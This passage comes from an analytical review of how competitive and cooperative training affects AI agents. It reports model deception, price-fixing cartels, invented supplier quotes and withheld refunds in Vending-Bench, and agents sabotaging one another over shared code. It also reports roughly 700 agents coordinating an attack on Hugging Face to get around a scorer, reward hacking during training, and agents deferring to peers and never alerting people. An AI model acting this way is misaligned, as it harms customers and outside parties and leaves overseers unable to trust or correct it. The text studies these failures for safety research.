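| Social media: harmful encouragement | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |

One trained model described a watch case as "soft and flexible silicone", although the product description did not mention silicone. Another reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the news article said at least 78.

The flagged rates rose under both methods in nine of the ten combinations of model and measure. The exception was Llama's rate of social media disinformation, which fell from 7.78 percent to 6.64 percent under one method and 5.53 percent under the other, even though its posts became more popular.

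The relative increases look much larger than the absolute ones. Misrepresentation in Qwen's pitches rose by 57 percent after rejection fine-tuning, from 0.91 to 1.43 percent, or from about 9 pitches in 1,024 to about 15. Its win rate hardly changed, so there is little sign that the false claims helped it sell. The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3 percent increase in sales with a 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from Llama models trained with different methods. The model that gained 6.3 points in sales had 5.7 percent more misrepresentation.

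Some of these changes could be due to chance. If we treat the messages as independent samples, Qwen's rise from 9 to 15 misleading pitches is only slightly larger than its standard error. The rise in Qwen's social media disinformation under text feedback, from 17 posts to 49, is about four standard errors, and Llama's fall from 80 to 57 is about two. The spreads that El and Zou report come from repeating GPT-4o's check three times, so they do not include sampling variation in the messages.

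### How much the wish to win explains

Misrepresentation can explain very little of Llama's success in sales. With text feedback, its win rate rose by 5.9 percentage points and its rate of misleading pitches by 0.3. Even if every additional misleading pitch had turned a loss into a win, the other 5.6 points would have to come from something else, such as better writing.

We can also calculate how much dishonesty the selection of winners could add to the training data. Let f be the share of messages with a false claim, and w the probability that such a message beats one without. The share of false messages among the winners is

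f² + 2f(1 − f)w.

This equals f if false claims make no difference (w = 0.5), and is just under 2f if they always win (w = 1). For Qwen's social media posts, f was 1.66 percent, so at most about 3.3 percent of the winning posts should contain disinformation. The trained models reached 3.97 and 4.79 percent. The excess could be chance, or training on winning posts may have taught Qwen a more dramatic style, which then led it to invent more details.

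El and Zou compare trained models with untrained ones, so they cannot separate the effect of selecting winners from that of further training on the model's own writing. A useful control would be a model trained in the same way on one message chosen at random from each pair.

A repeat of the experiment used a different simulated audience, described by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town or the country. The trained models again won more often. Misrepresentation and populism rose for both models under both methods, but election disinformation did not change on average and harmful encouragement fell slightly. After rejection fine-tuning, Qwen's social media disinformation rose by 139 percent with the first audience but fell by 12 percent with the second. The effect therefore depends on the audience. Populism rose most consistently, but counting it as misalignment is a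 judgement, since a populist statement can accurately express a candidate's views.

The ability to persuade carried over to real people. In 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2 percent), participants preferred the product descriptions from the Llama model trained with text feedback. The test did not measure whether false claims caused this preference.

GPT-4o's grades are less certain. They matched human judgements on 18 of 20 examples for four of the measures and on 16 of 20 for harmful encouragement. But each check included only ten harmless examples, too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of several percent. A rate that high would exceed the entire rate of misrepresentation. A more enthusiastic style might also trigger more false alarms.

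*Moloch's Bargain* is still the best evidence here that training on competitive success can change a model's honesty, because the prompts stayed the same. It is weaker evidence about learned goals, because the test products were new but the task and the kind of audience were the same as in training. The results would look the same whether the model had learnt to win customers over or had learnt an embellished style.

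### Business training in Claude Opus 4.7

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 gives evidence from a much more capable commercial model. Anthropic had trained the previous version, Opus 4.7, in business skills and robustness against adversarial agents. It found that this training had "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty", and left the training out of Opus 4.8.

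Both models took Vending-Bench 2, a test by the company Andon Labs in which a model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. The model starts with $500, finds suppliers, negotiates by email and sets prices. Its score is its final bank balance. The table shows the balances at two levels of reasoning effort.

| Model | High effort | Maximum effort |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | $7,971 | $10,937 |
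| Opus 4.8 | $5,787 | $2,992 |

Opus 4.8 earned 27 percent less than Opus 4.7 at high effort and 73 percent less at maximum effort. Anthropic explains that Opus 4.8 fell for scams more easily and negotiated worse deals. It did not show the same misconduct as Opus 4.7, but Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that it still took part in price cartels, to a lesser extent than its predecessors.

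A comparison between two versions is weaker evidence than a controlled ablation, in which a developer trains the same model twice and leaves out one part the second time. Opus 4.8 also differs from Opus 4.7 in other ways. For example, it is more honest about flawed code, which may reflect other changes to its training. Andon Labs also observed some unexpected capability failures, which could explain part of the lost income. Anthropic says it investigates how individual training environments affect its models, so it may have stronger evidence than this comparison, but the system card does not include an ablation or describe the rewards.

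We therefore don't know whether the training rewarded lying directly. It may have rewarded good deals without checking how the model got them, which would be a misspecified reward. It may instead have rewarded only honest deals, and the model may have generalised badly from a hostile setting to suppliers who were not trying to cheat it. The first problem calls for a better reward, and the second calls for training with more varied partners.

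A model can resist deception without practising it. In a later Anthropic experiment, a model chose between options, such as two routes, using reports from four scripted scouts, one of whom sometimes lied. The model could identify the liar by comparing overlapping reports. Newer models were generally better at this, and they could not gain by lying themselves. Training on tasks like this might restore some of the protection against scammers without rewarding dishonesty, though the experiment only tested models that were already trained.

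### Vending machines in competition

In Vending-Bench Arena, several models run vending machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another. Each model has an instructed incentive, a prompt to do whatever it takes to maximise its bank balance.

Claude Opus 4.6 responded by organising a price-fixing cartel. It recruited all three of its competitors, according to the website Claude World's summary of the tests. In the single-player version, where it averaged just over $8,000, it told a supplier that it bought only from them, though it had also ordered from others. It also invented lower quotes from competing suppliers and avoided paying refunds, which it later listed among its successful strategies. Andon Labs also found deceptive and power-seeking behaviour in Opus 4.7 and another Anthropic model, Mythos Preview, but reported none in Opus 4.8.

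Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5, released in June, as a step back toward the earlier models. The news site NeuronFeed reports that it was the only model to initiate price-fixing when it competed against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in the Arena. In separate business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With so few runs, a gap at least this large would arise about one time in ten even if both models were equally likely to form cartels.

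Fable 5 called price-fixing unethical and illegal, even in a simulation, and then pursued it as "market stabilization". Andon Labs suggests that models misbehave if their training rewarded it, but avoid thinking of themselves as bad. The test cannot confirm the claim about training, because it shows only how the finished model behaves. The model's reasoning does show that it could recognise the rule it was about to break, so ignorance does not explain its behaviour.

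Claude Opus 5 earned an average of $11,182 in the single-player test in July, the highest score at that point. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reports that it finished the Arena with about $7,000, behind GPT-5.6 Sol with about $7,400 and ahead of Kimi K3 with about $3,200. Opus 5 also invented competitors' quotes. It noted that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, but later proposed similar arrangements. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* adds that Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all runs, while GPT broke two and Kimi one.

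Counting broken truces is a poor way to measure harm. Breaking an agreement to keep prices high is dishonest towards the other sellers, but customers benefit from the lower prices. Refunds are easier to judge because withholding them hurts customers directly. Opus 5 paid only $8.54 in refunds across six Arena runs.

These tactics were not necessary for success. GPT-5.5 earned more than Opus 4.7 in the Arena, and its only reported misconduct was joining price cartels. An instruction to maximise profit therefore does not make every capable model lie to suppliers or withhold refunds. The models must differ because of their training, but the test cannot show which part of the training matters. The opponents also changed between rounds, so the models under test do not account for all the differences between rounds.

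### Collusion in pricing

Joseph Bertrand described a simple form of price competition in which sellers offer the same product and customers buy from the cheapest. Suppose three sellers each pay 10 per item, and 30 customers each buy one item. If all three charge 14, each sells ten items and earns 40. A seller that charges slightly less than 14 gets every customer and earns almost 120. The others then have a reason to undercut it, and the price falls towards 10.

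If the sellers meet repeatedly, they can keep the price at 14 by threatening to drop to 10 permanently after anyone undercuts them. Each seller then earns 40/(1 − γ) by keeping to the high price, where γ is the discount factor, while undercutting earns about 120 once and nothing afterwards. The high price is stable if 40/(1 − γ) ≥ 120, or γ ≥ 2/3. With n sellers the threshold is 1 − 1/n, or 7/8 for eight sellers, so collusion is harder to sustain in a larger group but still possible if the sellers value future profits enough.

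Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three to eight language-model agents played a game of this kind. All had the same costs, and each aimed to maximise its own profit. When they could message each other privately, they began to collude almost immediately. One wrote in the first round that a price war "just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices.

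The agents also matched one another's prices to the penny when they couldn't communicate directly and could see only a public list of prices. Anthropic counts this as collusion too. Matching alone is not sufficient evidence, because sellers that compete fiercely also end up charging the same price. Distinguishing collusion from competition requires knowing how far the price stays above cost, and Anthropic gives no price levels for this version of the game.

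In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Emilio Calvano and colleagues trained simple pricing programs in simulated markets, where each program's reward was its own profit. The programs learnt to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to higher prices. This retaliation shows that the programs had learnt to discourage undercutting, and had not simply failed to learn how to compete.

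In that experiment, profit was a training incentive that shaped the programs' behaviour from the start. Anthropic's agents began with what language models learn from text, including how cartels work, and colluded within a few rounds without any training on the game. Forcing one of them to cut its price would show whether they also retaliate.

Anthropic suggests that similar agents can collude more easily, since copies of the same model tend to make the same choices. But similarity does not always help them. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, the agents all settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards.

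### Agents with incompatible tasks

Agents can also come into conflict when nobody has told them to compete. In another experiment from the same study, Anthropic gave three copies of a model access to one shared program and asked each to rewrite it in a different programming language, so at most one could succeed. At first, none of the copies knew about the others. Each run lasted four hours, and every model took part in 120 runs.

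All the models tested soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged one another's work and protected their own, sometimes disguising what they were doing. Anthropic classified a run as ending in a truce if all three agents agreed on a solution, by force if one agent locked the others out, and by passivity if all but one gave up. Some runs never reached a settlement.

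Ninety-eight percent of runs with Claude Mythos 5 ended in a truce. Most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or remained unresolved. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models reached a settlement within two hours.

The 98 percent figure makes Mythos 5 look more peaceful than it was, because it reflects only how each run ended. In some runs, an agent locked out the others before restoring their access and agreeing to a truce. In a real system, taking control by force could do serious damage before any truce was reached. Anthropic concludes that more capable models do not necessarily coordinate better and can take forceful action more quickly.

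Agents can behave strategically even when they settle a conflict peacefully. Some Mythos 5 agents agreed to compare the speed of their versions and keep the best one. The agent working in Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself not to appear to choose them for that reason. The losing agents accepted the result and abandoned their own instructions.

This experiment does not show that the models had learnt to value conflict. Each agent had an ordinary task and met an obstacle, and its hostility may have come from persistence combined with a wrong guess about the others' intentions. Many of the truces came once the agents realised that the others had conflicting instructions. An agent that valued defeating the others would have had no reason to stop then.

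### Separating training from instructions

A stronger experiment would vary both the training and the prompt. One copy of a model could train on winning sales pitches and a control copy on pitches chosen at random. Researchers could then test both copies with a prompt to sell a product and with a prompt to give a customer neutral advice. The table shows how the first copy's rate of false claims would depend on the effect of training.

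| Effect of training on winning pitches | Prompt to sell | Prompt to advise |
|---|---|---|
| None | Same as control | Same as control |
| A habit tied to selling | Higher than control | Same as control |
| A general tendency to say what persuades | Higher than control | Higher than control |

Changing the audience would reveal more about the model's goal. If customers could check every claim and rejected false ones, a model that had learnt to win them over should become more accurate, provided it knew about the checks. A model that had only learnt an embellished style would keep exaggerating and lose sales. El and Zou propose a related experiment in which real people give feedback during training, because people may notice and punish invented facts.

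Anthropic has already varied both the model and the prompt in a test of single agents. It gave Claude models computer tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, with prompts that either encouraged or discouraged unauthorised workarounds. Opus 4.8 used these workarounds less often than earlier Claude models under every prompt, and prompts that discouraged them reduced the rate further. Vending-Bench could use the same design by adding a prompt that asks the agent to run its business honestly as well as profitably.

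## What language models learn from being trained to cooperate

Training models to work together gives them less reason to mislead one another, but it can also teach them to help one another when their developers want them to work alone. The main evidence comes from an incident in July 2026, and developers have published little about the training behind it.

### What developers have disclosed

According to the newsletter Understanding AI, OpenAI now sometimes trains models alongside other agents, gives them tools for messaging one another and encourages them to achieve objectives together. Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent systems at OpenAI and has described its approach in interviews, called this training very difficult. Earlier reasoning models had learnt to think alone, and messages from other agents disrupted their work.

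OpenAI's technical report on the July incident describes how its models learn to use an official collaboration tool. With this tool, a model can start a few sub-agents, give them parts of a task and exchange information with them. Moonshot AI, by contrast, kept Kimi K2.5's sub-agents fixed and trained only the orchestrator.

Neither account of OpenAI's training explains how the reward is calculated. Shared objectives suggest a team reward, which makes a message worth sending only if it improves the result, whereas a bonus for communicating would reward messages even when they didn't help. Without knowing which rewards OpenAI used, we can't tell whether its models learnt to help a team succeed or to collaborate whenever they could.

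### The Hugging Face incident

In July, OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to test how well its models could attack software. In each task, an agent must retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, by exploiting one specified weakness in a program. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately, but they found a way to leave messages for one another on a shared service.

The main independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 of these agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most ran on an internal research model, and about 5 percent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

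The agents mainly wanted to find out how the scorer worked. They already knew how to calculate the flags, but they believed that the scorer would read the record of their work and reject any flag they had obtained in the wrong way. They attacked another company to get around this check, but OpenAI had not set it up, so a calculated flag would have earned full marks. The scoring rule alone cannot explain their behaviour, which depended on what they believed the rule to be.

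The researchers used a language model to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The table shows selected motives, and an agent could have more than one.

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
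| Helping other agents | 21 |

These classifications, which METR did not have time to check carefully, suggest that most agents joined because they expected to benefit, but agents also shared discoveries that did not help with their own tasks. Each agent had its own task and score, so a selfish agent could have read the messages, taken what it needed and contributed nothing. The researchers did not notice any agent doing this.

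Some agents even risked failing their own task to run experiments that would give the others information about the scorer. Many of them believed they had already spoiled their own chances by seeing the flag, which makes their choice weaker evidence of strong altruism. Suppose an experiment ruins an agent's own attempt but raises the chances of 100 others by one percentage point each, for a total gain of one expected success. An agent that values another's success at w times its own should volunteer if w exceeds its own chance of success. An agent with a 50 percent chance would therefore need a w above 0.5, while one with a 1 percent chance would need a w only above 0.01.

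The agents' reasoning partly fits this explanation. One volunteer wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." The agent that first proposed one type of experiment cancelled its own attempt because the risk to its task seemed too high. But another volunteer wrote, "We should obey collective", which sounds more like deference than a comparison of benefits.

### Rewards for cheating

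OpenAI reviewed the model's earlier training and found that it had rewarded similar behaviour. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but it gained access to the original and copied it. In another, an agent had to set the time shown on a social media post, but its interface had no such function, so it took control of the system to change the time. Both agents received a positive reward.

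Cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the research model, and out-of-bounds probing increased during at least one of them. The reward in these cases was misspecified, like the points the boat collected in Coast Runners. Training reinforced the shortcuts that worked, which gave the model a direct reason to look for them.

The increase alone does not show how much of the behaviour the rewards caused, because a model that becomes more capable during training will find more shortcuts even if it is no more inclined to look for them. Rewards for cheating also do not explain why agents helped one another, since an agent can cheat alone.

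### Persistence on tasks that no model had solved

OpenAI's 898 ExploitGym tasks included 198 (22 percent) that no model had ever answered correctly. These made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. This is strong evidence that agents went to the board because they were stuck.

The number of unsolved tasks may differ from the number of impossible ones. According to METR, ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs are impossible to exploit through the specified weakness. That estimate and the number of unsolved tasks could both be right if models sometimes obtained the flag without exploiting that weakness.

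OpenAI also found that agents with more room to reason were more likely to take part. This could be because longer runs gave them more chances to find the board, even if they became no more willing to break rules as they worked. If an agent has a 1 percent chance of finding the board in each hour, its chance of having found it is about 10 percent after 10 hours and 39 percent after 50.

Persistence can explain why agents kept searching after reaching a dead end, but not why an agent that found the board would spend effort on tasks other than its own.

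### Training with a collaboration tool

OpenAI's reviews found rare cases in training where agents collaborated through improvised channels while the official tool was switched off. In May, for example, an agent that lacked a file it needed left a message asking others to upload it. OpenAI believes that agents first generalised this behaviour from training with the official tool, where collaboration was useful. Further training then reinforced it, which probably made the idea of a message board more obvious to agents in July. OpenAI's explanation does not claim that the models learnt to obey their peers.

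If this is right, two things went wrong. The model carried collaboration over to tasks meant for one agent, which resembles goal misgeneralisation, as when an agent that had learnt to follow an expert then followed an anti-expert. The reward was also at fault when the improvised channels earned reward. Some agents in the July tests came from a model that had trained while an earlier message board was active, so they may also have had direct practice.

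The measurements only partly support this explanation. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, while the rate of serious cases, such as agents sharing data they should not have shared, rose sharply. If training had simply reinforced communication, the overall rate should have risen too. The results fit better with the idea that training reinforced the messages most useful for completing tasks.

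Will Anderson, research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, writes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026) that OpenAI believes sub-agent training was an important cause of agents deferring to other agents. OpenAI's report does not make this claim. Anderson's post appeared on the same day as METR's findings and draws on a talk that OpenAI gave earlier in August.

Deference is still a plausible result of sub-agent training, because a sub-agent's job is to do what an orchestrator asks. METR traced the assignments of 30 randomly chosen agents and found that nine had received work originating with a single coordinating agent. However, agents ignored one another's requests to hold off. An OpenAI researcher suggested that collaboration training could explain why agents accepted requests from others, but the investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

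### Training runs that could separate the causes

A developer could separate these causes by extending the controlled ablation described earlier to several copies of a model, each with one change to its training. All copies would take the same test of solvable and impossible tasks. The table shows what each change should do if the corresponding cause matters.

| Change to training | Expected result on impossible tasks |
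|---|---|
| Give no reward for cheating or out-of-bounds probing | Less probing, even when the agent is alone |
| Reward agents for reporting that a task is impossible | Agents stop earlier and find the board less often |
| Leave out training with the collaboration tool | Agents that find the board contribute less to it |

The developer should also train copies with two or three of the changes at once, because their effects may multiply rather than add. Suppose 40 percent of agents search for a way around their task and half of those that search join the group, so 20 percent take part. Halving either rate reduces participation to 10 percent, and halving both reduces it to 5 percent. Adding the two separate 10-point reductions would wrongly predict that participation falls to zero.

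A further test could show whether a model has learnt to use other agents or to defer to them. Researchers could add a scripted agent to the message board and have it sometimes offer useful information and sometimes ask the model to abandon its own task. A model that had learnt only that other agents are useful would accept the information but refuse the request, while one that had learnt to defer would abandon its task.

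The test would also have to control for the prompt. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its production system prompt and software could reduce the tendency to compromise outside systems by more than a factor of 100. This effect does not show which part of training created the tendency. OpenAI has shut down the research model, so any controlled comparison will probably have to use other models.

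Comparing companies is a weaker alternative, because the two companies' models differ in many ways besides sub-agent training. Anderson notes that the UK AI Security Institute found instances of Anthropic's Mythos 5 coordinating across separate test runs. It would help to know whether Anthropic uses similar sub-agent training. Anderson would worry less if that training explained most of the behaviour than if models had learnt coordination as a general strategy for completing tasks.

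### Cooperative, relative and competitive rewards

Removing cooperative training would not necessarily make a group of agents safe. Anderson argues that each way of training agents together risks a different failure, though much of the argument is prediction.

| Training | Predicted failures | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | Collusion, deference to the group's goals, messages that people can't read | The Hugging Face incident fits, but its causes remain untested |
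| Relative performance | Free-riding, false claims of credit, hiding work from teammates | None presented |
| Competitive | Conflict, exploitation, attempts to gain power over other agents | Claude Opus 4.7's business training, without a published controlled comparison |

Suppose two agents working on a research problem are rewarded for relative performance, so that each receives its own score minus the other's. If one shares a discovery that raises its teammate's score from 2 to 5, its own reward falls by 3, so it has a reason to hide the discovery even though sharing would help the project. Anderson expects agents to obscure their contributions when they can see one another's work and training reinforces the best contributor.

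A difference reward avoids this problem because it is aligned with the team's result. False claims of credit are a risk mainly when a grader relies on the agents' own descriptions of what they did. Free-riding is a more obvious danger under a team reward when an agent has to give something up to contribute.

Anderson's evidence on competitive training is the dishonesty that Anthropic linked to Opus 4.7's business training. Anderson writes that this dishonesty disappeared when Anthropic left that training out, but the claim is too strong, since Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels. Anderson also predicts that agents trained to resist exploitation may hold on to their current goals more firmly and become harder to correct.

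Reducing one of these risks can increase another. OpenAI plans to train its models to resist manipulation through unverified channels, which should make them less likely to follow a group of strangers. But the training that Anthropic linked to Opus 4.7's dishonesty also included robustness against adversarial agents. Adding a language model grader to penalise bad behaviour may not solve the problem either. Anderson points out that if the behaviour still helps agents earn reward, they have an incentive to do it in ways the grader misses.

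### When agents accept correction only on their own

An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) shows that a group of agents can fail to be corrigible even if each member is corrigible on its own.

The analysis starts from an existing model with one agent, which can act, switch itself off or wait for a person's approval. Suppose the agent thinks an action is equally likely to be worth 4 or −2 to the person. Acting is worth 1 on average and switching off is worth 0. If the agent waits, a person who knows the true value will approve the action if it is worth 4 and stop it if it is worth −2. Waiting is therefore worth 0.5 × 4 = 2 on average, so the agent's uncertainty gives it a reason to wait.

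People also make mistakes. In the model, a person approves an action worth u with probability 1/(1 + e^(−u/β)), where a larger β means more mistakes. If the agent's estimate of u follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, Agrawal and colleagues prove that it prefers to wait as long as

|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β).

With σ = 2 and β = 1, the limit is 2. An agent that expects its action to be worth 1 waits, while one that expects 3 acts without asking.

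Now suppose two such agents want the same result. If the second agent acts, the first has to consider only what its own action would add. When the values of the two actions simply add up, the first agent faces the same choice as it would alone, so it still waits. Agrawal and colleagues prove that in this case the group is corrigible exactly when each agent is. But suppose each action is worth 1 on average and acting together brings an extra 2. If the second agent acts, the first expects to add 3, which is above the limit, so it acts too. The same is true for the second agent, so both acting without approval is a Nash equilibrium. If the person never made mistakes, waiting would never be worse than acting without approval in this shared-interest model.

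Agrawal and colleagues add a conflict of interest in a second example, from a preprint of the paper, in which two countries' AI systems detect the same cyber threat.

| | B acts | B waits | B switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A acts** | 3, 3 | 4, 2 | 4, 0 |
| **A waits** | 2, 4 | 6, 6 | 5, 0 |
| **A switches off** | 0, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |

If B is off, A gets 5 by waiting and 4 by acting, so A is corrigible on its own. If B acts, A gets 3 by acting and 2 by waiting. It is therefore an equilibrium for both agents to wait, and also for both to act, as in the stag hunt. The definition of a corrigible group requires agents to prefer waiting in every equilibrium, so this group does not meet it.

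The agents may still be likely to wait even if the definition isn't met. If B waits with probability p and otherwise acts, waiting is worth 2 + 4p to A and acting is worth 3 + p. Waiting is better if p is above 1/3, so two learners that both start by waiting half the time would move towards waiting. The danger that they act instead is greater if developers build systems that expect the worst of one another. An earlier paper, *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025), also models agents that can ask a person for supervision, but Agrawal and colleagues note that its results cover only simpler special cases.

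Anderson cites the result as one reason why safe agents may not form a safe group. The Hugging Face incident is not a clear example, because most agents probably found the message board while already looking for ways to cheat. The agents also had no obvious person to ask. In about 1,300 transcripts, METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting people, and none did. One agent did ask for permission before emailing a dataset's owner, but it asked the other agents, and it did not send the email after one of them refused.
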